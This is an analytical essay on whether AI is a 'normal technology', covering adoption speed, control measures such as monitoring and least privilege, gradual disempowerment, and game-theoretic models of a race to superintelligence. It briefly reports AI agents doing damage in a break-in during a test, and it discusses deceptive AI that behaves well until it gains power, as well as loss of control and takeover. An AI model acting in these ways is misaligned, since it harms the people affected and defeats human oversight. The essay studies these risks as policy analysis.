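Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's progress into four stages. Researchers invent methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Developers turn the methods into applications, which people and firms then adopt. Finally, use spreads through society, which can require new job descriptions, company structures and laws. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides hosted by the World Bank, uses programming to illustrate the stages. The language model is the method, a code editor with AI built in is the application, and early adopters use it to make simple apps. Society will have adapted when extremely personalised software is common.

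A breakthrough in methods speeds up only the first stage. Applications come slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, gathering better data as their driving improved, but this took over two decades because developers had to keep each round of practice safe. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so an AI cannot learn it by reading.

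Adoption takes time because people have to change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In hospitals, caution slows adoption further, often for good reason. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been predicting sepsis from the treatment.

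Diffusion is slower still. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners didn't gain much from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, which also meant hiring and training people differently.

Radiology illustrates the gap between stages. Ethan Zuckerman recalls in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) that Geoffrey Hinton told people nine years earlier to stop training radiologists, saying AI would obviously overtake them. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did then. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar across the economy, with tasks becoming cheap once machines take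 them over and people moving on to work that machines cannot yet do.

These precedents share a weakness. AI might help with its own adoption, by writing the software that connects it to a company's records or training the staff who use it, whereas an electric motor could not help redesign the factory. Political pressure could also remove some barriers. dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology* recounts a May 2025 debate in which Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, granted that slow diffusion was plausible but thought rapid progress much more likely. In his scenario, the United States and China set up special zones where companies can ignore many of the usual rules.

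### Capability and power

The second half of the argument concerns control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can measure intelligence on one scale, so they prefer to talk about capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better tools and knowledge. On this view, AI is one of those tools, so the right comparison is between an AI and people using AI.

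Doomers fear that as AI becomes more capable it will gain power, and that humans will then lose control of it. They mostly assume a sufficiently capable AI will get power whatever we do, so they want to make sure it has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene earlier, by not giving capable systems much power.

Ordinary engineering offers many ways to do this. A company can audit a system before using it and monitor it afterwards. It can install circuit breakers that stop the system when it crosses a safety limit, and apply "least privilege", giving a program access only to what its job requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems precisely what to do and checking that they do it. They do not want a person to approve every decision, because they think that person would soon start approving decisions without scrutiny, or that the company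 would lose business to a less careful rival.

They also think a dangerous system would usually fail long before anyone trusted it with much. If a robot broke traffic laws because its owner had asked for paperclips as quickly as possible, the owner would switch it off. A system that behaves well until it has power is harder to catch, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that AI can help solve.

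They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The astronomers took that chance seriously enough to keep measuring, which settled the question, so the example doesn't suggest that speculative risks can be ignored.

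Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise when companies deploy AI rather than when they develop it, but in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. The break-in also supports part of their account, because it was partly a failure of isolation and monitoring, which are defences they recommend. Their case leaves out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis. This is a large omission, since a government at war may be more eager than any company to hand power to AI.

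### Resilience

This view favours a policy of resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and adapt to it. The main alternative is nonproliferation, which means limiting who has powerful AI through export controls, licences or bans on publishing models. Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation would fail because the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread. They also think it would be brittle, because if most of the economy relied on two or three models, one flaw could affect everybody, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

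Phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords, shows how resilience works. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so making a model refuse such requests would annoy marketers and barely slow thieves. Email filters and safer browsers work better, and they also stop phishing emails that criminals write themselves.

Most measures of this kind are useful whatever AI turns out to be, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some are a gamble. Releasing models openly gives defenders good tools and prevents a few companies from controlling AI, but if superintelligence is possible, open release could also make it harder to contain. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course.

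The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about jobs but not the one about safety. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that the two arguments are separate. Slow diffusion explains why AI has not caused mass unemployment, but it does not protect anyone from criminals, who can use a new tool without first redesigning an organisation. A hacker may start using AI years before the hospital he attacks has adopted it.

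For misuse, the case depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have been finding software flaws at a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, but they mainly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems. Even so, in the early years 15-year-olds took down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at risk again, and they concede that the US government has done little to prepare. Resilience is a good policy in principle, but it depends on many institutions doing dull work competently, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that American government is bad at this.

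### What "normal" was supposed to mean

Much of the criticism has been about the title. Zuckerman agrees with the argument but thinks "normal" implies that AI behaves as understandably as earlier technologies did. For about a day in May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok answered most questions with debunked claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. The most likely explanation was an error in the hidden instructions that its developer adds to every query. Zuckerman, who has programmed for over 40 years, was used to computers doing exactly what he told them, and he doesn't think it is normal for developers to have to coax their machines.

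*AI is not normal technology*, a response on LessWrong, accepts that test scores exaggerate AI's usefulness and that it spreads slowly, but argues that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Other readers have wondered how a world where chief executives leave most of their decisions to AI could count as normal.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they want us to treat AI as we treat other powerful, general-purpose technologies. They had not meant that AI would be mundane or predictable. Powerful technologies usually have social effects that nobody foresees, and AI already has some. Few people expected chatbots to feed users' delusions, for example, while the wave of AI election manipulation that many had predicted did not arrive. They say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better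 title in an ideal world, but it would not have conveyed their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception to everything we know about technology.

This reply answers the LessWrong objection better than it answers Zuckerman's, because he was worried about unpredictable machines and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mostly about how unpredictable society is. It also concedes a lot. If "normal" allows for enormous effects and constant surprises, the remaining claim is that AI affects the world through a long chain of human decisions, and that people can intervene at many points along it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this almost tautological. It isn't a tautology, because someone who expects AI to improve itself and act on its own would deny it.

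The guide also corrects the original essay's emphasis on catastrophes, saying that resilience should cover diffuse harms too. It describes as puzzling the readers who came round to the essay's view because GPT-5 had disappointed them. The essay's forecast of slow change never depended on AI progress stalling, so a model's strength or weakness neither supports nor refutes it.

They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can make a new feature available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that doesn't mean they use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Instant deployment explains why AI feels so fast. In the 1990s, the price of computers and the slowness of dial-up gave people years to get used to the internet. With AI, they have to decide whether to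 use each new ability as soon as it exists.

### Steady progress and sudden effects

"Gradual" can describe an AI's abilities or their effects, and abilities can grow gradually while their effects arrive suddenly. Suppose an AI can do one-minute tasks today, and the length of the tasks it can do doubles every six months. A company will pay for it only when it can do a full eight-hour day's work unsupervised. The AI can work for 16 minutes after two years and 256 minutes, a little over four hours, after four years, so the company still hasn't bought it. Six months later, after the ninth doubling, it can work for 512 minutes, which is more than eight hours, and the company replaces a whole department.

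On a sudden path, the AI would go from 16 minutes to 512 overnight, and even the engineers would have no warning. If progress were continuous, anyone who had plotted the doublings could have warned the department years ahead, giving it time to prepare, but people who looked only at sales would not have known they needed to.

How gradually the economy adopts AI depends a lot on how thresholds differ between companies. If some can use an AI that works for ten minutes, others need one that can work for a week, and others have to wait for a change in the law, companies will adopt it steadily over time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect roughly this, since they think the effects will reach different industries at different times. But if most companies are waiting for the same threshold, they will all buy at once.

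### Capability and adoption in 2026

METR, the independent evaluator, measures something close to the quantity in this example. A model's "50% time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. A correction in March lowered some recent values by up to 20%. By May the best model had reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

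AI companies are the clearest case of rapid adoption. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Both figures are Anthropic's own, about its own product, and the second relies on ratings made by its own models.

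Other figures are much closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) reported that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, it would take about ten more years to reach 80%. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Thompson also concluded, from average growth and unemployment below 5%, that the economy looked as one would expect if AI were a normal technology.

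Much of what AI adds to programmers' output may be lost before it reaches customers. In a study reported by MIT Sloan in September 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. This is the gap between capability and use that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and it appears even in programming, the occupation where AI is strongest.

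So far, this evidence favours the gradualists on the economy. But the company in the invented example would also have reported no benefit for four and a half years, so we can't infer from flat figures whether the next decade will be slow. METR's headline figure is the length of task a model can complete half the time, and most employers can't use a model that fails that often. They may be waiting for one that succeeds 99% of the time, which could arrive several doublings later.

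Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. That now looks less likely. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that charity is a poor test, because people often give willingly. That is a fair objection, but beating professionals by that margin should still make us less sure that people are already almost as persuasive as anything could be.

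The most important test of the gradualist view is AI research itself. AI laboratories avoid most of the usual limits on speed, because their staff build the tools they use and face little regulation. If AI can make better AI there, its abilities could get far ahead of the rest of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect this to produce superintelligence, since better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, such as the need to run experiments on people. They add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's 26% is well short of recursive self-improvement, because people still supervise the work, but its rise from under 1% in six months is the change gradualists have most reason to watch.

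### Losing influence without a disaster

Gradual change can be far from neutral. If AI added one percentage point to economic growth every year, no single year would feel dramatic, but after 40 years people would be almost 50% richer than they would have been without it. Slow harm adds up too. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions and inequality, and they list job losses, surveillance and the decline of the free press among the dangers of AI as a normal technology.

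Some scholars think the slow dangers could be existential. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The "race" ending of *AI 2027* is an example. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, where individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total.

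Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake recordings have made it hard to agree on what is true. Criminals break into homes through internet-connected refrigerators and mirrors, then use networks of such devices to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others worse. For example, people who trust nothing they read cannot easily organise a response to an attack. By then a fairly modest shock could bring down the whole system.

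The last step, to permanent collapse, is the hardest to establish. Societies have recovered from wars and plagues, and a collapse would have to be unusually deep to be permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their concerns roughly match Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks, but that her account relies heavily on attackers, whereas they worry about the current path of capitalism. They consider such risks very serious but unlikely to be existential.

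*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without an attack or a collapse. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy. A less obvious reason is that economies and governments need people in order to function, and nobody has seen what happens when that need disappears.

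Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people get their money by working. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, that money goes elsewhere, and companies will gradually make more of what its new holders want. Nobody has to plan this, because a company that keeps people in charge of every decision loses to one that doesn't, and young people stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over. Wages may give no warning, since in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, they rise for years as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete.

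Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives citizens leverage even under a dictator, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States funded by oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and the same could happen in a state funded by taxes from AI companies. If machines also did the policing, protest would be much less effective. Elections could continue as before while politicians relied on AI to draft laws that few people could understand.

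Culture has a similar safeguard. An ideology that destroys its followers eventually runs out of people to spread it, but AI systems could keep spreading it without them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one system to rescue another would move the problem rather than solve it. If governments taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for example, people would depend entirely on the state just when the state had stopped depending on them. AI companies would also use their growing wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

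The process could begin well before AI replaces anybody outright. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, points out that workers will probably first compete with teams made up of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work systematically reflects values that people working alone would not have expressed, human influence will have shrunk even though a human still nominally does the job.

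### Richer but less powerful

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, people stay rich, or get richer, while their share of influence falls. In the absolute version, they struggle to get even food and shelter in an economy that looks prosperous.

As an invented example, suppose that people control all the spending in an economy of 100. AI then makes the economy ten times bigger, but people control only 200 of the 1,000, and businesses run by AI control the rest. People have twice as much to spend as before, which is well above neutral, but they now bid for land against businesses with four times their money. If everyone spends the same fraction of their budget on land, people end up with a fifth of it. The economy as a whole is positive-sum, but the land in it is zero-sum, because a field used for a data centre can't be farmed. If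 people need more than a fifth of the land to feed themselves, they won't have enough food, even though they are twice as rich.

Whether relative disempowerment is neutral, good or bad depends on what counts as a payoff. People gain in money, but if having a say in the future counts as well, they may lose more than they gain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the loss of influence as permanent disempowerment only if people have no realistic way of getting it back. This condition is useful because people often hand over decisions, such as to doctors and pilots, and can usually change their minds.

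Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep people in control because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. That seems right until the AI becomes more reliable than its supervisors. Supervision then becomes an added cost, and the same market pressure encourages companies to cut it. Former employees may also have no control over a company that controls its AI perfectly.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that people would fight back. Kasirzadeh (and likewise Kulveit and colleagues), Jedlička argues, includes only the feedback that makes things worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which rarely happens in history. This is a little unfair. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance, although their resistance only prompts more of it, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why people might notice the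 problem and still fail to stop it. But Jedlička is right that anyone who forecasts decades of steady decline has to explain why no election, strike or revolution interrupts it. OpenAI's decision to hold back a model after the incidents of 2026 is a small example of the corrective feedback that Jedlička finds missing.

Opposition may not be gradual either. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by people *expecting* powerful AI, whether or not it ever arrives. In a bank run, customers who believe that a sound bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, a government that expects its rival to have superintelligence in two years may act on that belief now, even if the gradualists are right and superintelligence is decades away.

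## Game theory: whether a race to superintelligence is zero-sum

How fast a government wants AI to advance depends partly on what it expects other governments to do. American politicians and AI executives often describe a race with China, and many conclude that slowing down would let China win. Whether they are right depends on a few payoffs and probabilities, which game theorists have modeled in several ways.

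In the simplest model, two states each choose whether to race to build superintelligence or hold back. A state can end up racing alone, holding back with its rival, racing against its rival, or holding back alone. Which game they are playing depends on how they rank these four outcomes.

### Prisoner's dilemma, chicken and stag hunt

If a race is a prisoner's dilemma, each state's best outcome is to race alone, its second best is for both to hold back, its third is for both to race, and its worst is to hold back alone. Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and Albert Tucker later named it. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately, and each does better by betraying the other.

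Chicken differs only in the order of the two worst outcomes. A joint race is now the worst, so dangerous that a state would rather hold back alone and lose. But each state still wants to race if the other will give way, so each has a reason to look reckless.

In a stag hunt, each side's best outcome is for both to hold back, followed by racing alone, both racing, and holding back alone. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, although either could catch a hare alone. Both prefer a stag to a hare, but neither wants to wait for the stag if the other has gone after hares.

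In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own choice. According to the research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, the prisoner's dilemma has only one such equilibrium, in which both players defect (here, by racing), while the stag hunt also has one in which both cooperate. In chicken, one side races and the other gives way.

None of these games is zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, anything that helps one side hurts the other, but in all three of these games both states prefer holding back together to racing together. Calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma therefore implies that it is not zero-sum.

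### The same race at different levels of risk

In this invented example, two states can either race to build advanced AI or hold back, and their payoffs are measured against a world without it. If both hold back, they develop AI slowly and safely, and each gains 6. The winner of a race gains 10 and the loser gets 0. If there is a catastrophe, each loses 20, whoever caused it. If both race and nothing goes wrong, each has an even chance of winning.

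Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe when one state races, and *q* the risk when both do. A lone racer gains 10 with probability 1 − *p* and loses 20 with probability *p*, so on average it gets 10 − 30*p*. Its rival gets 0 or loses 20, which averages −20*p*. If both race, each state averages 5 if there is no catastrophe and loses 20 if there is, for an overall average of 5 − 25*q*.

| *p* | *q* | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
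|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 8.5 | 6 | 3.75 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 20% | 4 | 6 | 0 | −4 | Stag hunt |
| 5% | 50% | 8.5 | 6 | −7.5 | −1 | Chicken |
| 20% | 50% | 4 | 6 | −7.5 | −4 | Holding back is always best |

The rows differ only in their risks, but each is a different game. With the risks in the bottom row, each state does better by holding back, no matter what its rival does, so they would not need a treaty as long as both understood the danger.

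A state that expects its rival to hold back should race only if 10 − 30*p* is more than 6, so *p* must be below about 13%. A state that expects its rival to race should join in only if 5 − 25*q* is more than −20*p*, so *q* must be below 0.2 + 0.8*p*. If *p* and *q* are equal, this is true at any risk below 100%, because joining doesn't make the catastrophe more likely and gives the state a chance of winning.

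The two states' payoffs add up to 12 if both hold back, 10 if someone wins safely, and −40 in a catastrophe. The race would be constant-sum, and so equivalent to a zero-sum game, only if the risk were zero and restraint were worth 5 each rather than 6. Every total would then be 10. (With equal risks of 20% and restraint worth nothing, the *expected* totals would also match, but both states would still lose in an actual catastrophe, so both would want a safer race.)

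In the constant-sum version, both states race. Racing is worth 5 to each of them on average, the same as if both held back, so neither regrets it and a treaty would make neither better off.

### When the rival would hold back

The 13% threshold follows from a general rule. If its rival holds back, a state should race only when the risk of catastrophe is below 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is how bad the state thinks catastrophe is divided by how good it thinks victory is, both compared with mutual restraint. In the invented race, victory is 4 better than restraint and catastrophe is 26 worse, so *k* is 6.5 and the threshold is about 13%. A state that considers extinction nine times as bad as victory is good should hold back at any risk above 10%. If *k* is 99, the threshold falls to 1%.

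This is a good argument against the common assumption that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks doom is unlikely can still prefer a mutual halt if they think doom would be much worse than winning would be good. But the argument requires the alternative to racing to be tolerable. A ruler who is dying, or who expects to lose power without a technological victory, may value winning far more than a typical citizen does.

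The loser's payoff doesn't appear in the rule. Fear of defeat, however great, can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that expects its rival to hold back doesn't expect to be defeated. But it does make trusting the rival harder. With both risks at 20%, a state in the invented race should hold back if it is at least 67% sure that its rival will. If the loser's payoff were −20 instead of 0, the state would need to be at least 86% sure.

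In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the racers' own premises and conclude that the race is a stag hunt. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care above all about survival. They argue that under these assumptions a race exposes its participants to war, loss of control of the AI, and the collapse of their own political systems. Such states would rather avoid these risks, so each will race only if it expects others to. They call this a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt.

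In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1, and holding back alone 0. (Their table gives these values only if one reads the column player's payoff first.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees even an 11% chance that its rival will, so they think even quite unreliable inspections could work. But this result depends on the large gap between 10 and 2, and the 67% in the invented race comes from a much smaller gap.

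The argument also depends heavily on the assumption about survival, which implies that dominating the world has no value beyond keeping the winner safe. If the winner in the invented race gained 6 rather than 10, a lone racer would do worse than under mutual restraint at any risk above zero. But if a government also wants dominance for its own sake, its ranking of the outcomes can change back to that of a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman are right that most arguments for racing are presented as defensive, but governments do not always stick to the motives they claim.

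*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race as either of the two games, depending on the numbers used. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, exactly one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects safety.

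The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, less than a half. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*.

Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but loses *c*. If the gain is bigger than the loss, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise they are in a coordination game, in which mutual caution is as stable as mutual acceleration and better for both.

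For example, suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and the slower country has a 25% chance of coming first. Accelerating gains 2, so a shared loss of 1 would not deter anyone, but a loss of 3 would. If the slower country had a 45% chance, accelerating would gain only 0.4, and a loss of 1 would be enough to deter it. People who want less racing usually try to convince governments that AI is more dangerous. The RAND formula suggests that it would also help if accelerating gave countries less of an advantage.

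Abraham and colleagues assume that *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, which is the case of equal *p* and *q* in the invented race. This assumption rules out chicken, because once one country has accelerated, the other does no further damage to safety by joining in. They list this among their model's limitations, and it is a serious one because a second careless project adds another chance for something to go wrong.

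They also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in which AGI has some chance of arriving each round and countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. In the prisoner's dilemma where accelerating gains 2 and costs 1, a 10% chance of AGI per round means mutual caution is stable only if it earns a country at least 0.11 more per round than defecting would. If the chance is 50%, caution has to earn at least 1 more. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI seems nearer, which is when it matters most.

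A country that abandons caution first will often earn more in the meantime, so this condition may fail even early on. The threat of retaliation can help. If both countries accelerate permanently as soon as one does, each may prefer to stay cautious, provided that AGI is probably far off and both earn more by being cautious than by racing. But AGI ends the game, so there is no later round in which to punish a country that reaches it by cheating.

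### When the rival is already racing

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) reaches the much gloomier conclusion that a bigger potential catastrophe does not deter the race at all. In the model, two players can each deploy AGI or wait, and the first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize. If the AGI is misaligned, both suffer the catastrophe. More time for safety research raises the chance that the AGI is safe.

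Suppose deployment costs 1, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and each player would lose 20 in a catastrophe. A player who considers only its own profit should deploy when the prize is worth at least 6.25, since 80% of 6.25 covers the cost of 1 and the expected loss of 4. But a player who compares leading with following should deploy once the prize is worth 1.25, because the follower faces the same expected loss of 4. That loss cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the cost of 1.

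Tan calls the range of prizes between 1.25 and 6.25 the "suicide region", where players deploy although they expect to lose by it. If players lost 40 in a catastrophe instead of 20, they would still start to deploy at 1.25, but deployment would not be worthwhile until the prize reached 11.25. A bigger catastrophe therefore makes the suicide region bigger. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes attacking less attractive.

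The algebra is right, but the result depends heavily on comparing leading with following. If the prize is worth 3, the leader expects to lose 2.6 and the follower to lose 4. If neither deploys, both get 0, which is better than either loss. The suicide region is therefore a stag hunt with the players in the bad equilibrium. Tan gets his result by assuming that if one side waits, the other will deploy. He defends this by saying that RAND's 2025 model describes countries before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way.

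Even during a race, the cost of a catastrophe cancels out of a state's decision only if the catastrophe is equally likely whichever player deploys. In the invented race, suppose *p* is 5% and *q* is 20%. A state whose rival is racing gets 0 on average if it joins and −1 if it stays out, so it joins. If catastrophe cost 40 instead of 20, joining would give −4 and staying out −2, so the state would stay out. A larger catastrophe therefore deters a state from joining, as long as joining would make the catastrophe more likely.

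Unequal risks can also make things worse. A player who believes it is safer than its rival has an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If it thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, deploying first lowers its expected loss from catastrophe by 2 units. That is more than the 1 unit it gives up by deploying, so it should deploy even if the prize is worth nothing. Such a player races harder the more it fears catastrophe. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. They can't all be right that their company is the safest, but if they all act on that belief, the race still speeds up.

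Tan also predicts that "warning shots", disasters that fall short of killing everyone, will not slow the race, because first place would still be worth everything. OpenAI's decision to hold back a model after the incidents of 2026 is weak evidence against this, since a company gives up far less by delaying a product than by conceding superintelligence.

RAND's later paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, June 2026), treats the race as a contest in which each side can interfere with the other. It starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, because each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds and the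 option of a pre-emptive strike, and finds that each makes the situation less stable.

Abraham and colleagues found that repetition could support restraint. Repetition lets states punish a cheat, but it also gives them more chances to worry about falling behind, so we can't assume that a longer race is either safer or more dangerous. Root finds more hope in risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment, because they could create the conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. This is closer to the case in which racing together is riskier than racing alone, which is why the size of the danger can matter in Root's analysis when it doesn't in Tan's.

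### How many corners the racers cut

A state that races still has to decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the oldest of these models, covers only this decision and leaves out the option of not building AI. Each team has a skill level and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI is safe equals the winning team's safety level, so a winning team with safety 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

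A team's "enmity" is how much it minds losing. To the team, its own success is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's success 1 minus the enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the invented race, the loser's payoff of 0 is two thirds of the way from −20 (disaster) to 10 (success), so its enmity is one third.

A team that cuts its safety precautions slightly is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. In equilibrium these effects balance. Suppose differences in skill can matter as much as dropping every precaution, and no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. At an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the two teams' enmity falls to a half, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

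The race is more dangerous when teams know how skilled they are. For two hostile teams, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each knows only its own skill, because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners to catch up. The risk is also 67% if they know each other's skill as well, because the leader then cuts corners whenever the second team is close behind. When enmity is a half, the risk is zero if teams know nothing, 56% if they know only their own skill, and 42% if they know each other's as well.

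These percentages are not forecasts. They follow from the assumptions, including that teams cannot stay out of the race and that speed always comes at the expense of safety. If skill matters much more than haste, the risk is small even between hostile teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches in which recklessness gives no advantage, merging teams, and building trust between them.

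Their finding about knowledge seems to conflict with the usual advice to monitor rivals closely. Restraint in a stag hunt requires each side to know whether the other is racing, but inspectors who check for this will probably also learn how close the other is to winning, which is the knowledge that creates the danger here. Tan similarly concludes that reliable monitoring calms both sides while AGI is distant, but that a state may rush out an unsafe system of its own if it learns its rival is about to succeed.

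The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections have to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing enough to weaken the inspected state. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a favourable case for inspections, because a project to build it would need the very largest data centres, which inspectors could tell apart from ordinary civilian ones, and because a state doesn't depend on a superintelligence it hasn't built. They admit this would change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with much less computing power.

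### Whether the winner takes everything

All of these models depend on how bad it is to come second. The strongest argument that the winner takes everything is that if AI can improve AI fast enough, a lead of a few months could become permanent. After 1945, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just four years, because it could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A state with superintelligence might be able to stop all others from building it. If it could also disable its rivals' nuclear weapons, they would have no way to resist.

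Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, writes that superintelligence would give those who have it "complete dominance over those who don't". Katzke and Futerman quote this, along with Amodei's call for a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". In this view, a state that holds back relies on its rival's good behaviour to stay independent, and can't reverse that choice later. Even someone who thinks such a takeover unlikely could reasonably make large sacrifices to avoid it.

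The case depends on a sudden leap, however. If AI's military value grows gradually, other states can keep up or intervene before the leader gets too far ahead. Gradualists expect gradual growth, so they have little reason to accept the argument. The leader would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, and its success would depend on submarines and missiles as well as on how intelligent its AI is.

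Katzke and Futerman's best reply is that the prize and the danger grow together. An AI that could defeat a nuclear power could also defeat the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. If its abilities jumped so quickly that no rival could react, its makers would have very little time to test it. One therefore cannot raise the winner's payoff in the invented race far above 10 while leaving the risk at 5%.

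Americans could lose even if their country won the race. A superintelligence that could dominate other countries could also dominate the country that built it, so the few people who controlled it might not need the agreement of voters, courts or the army. A race would increase this risk, because the project would have to be quick and secret.

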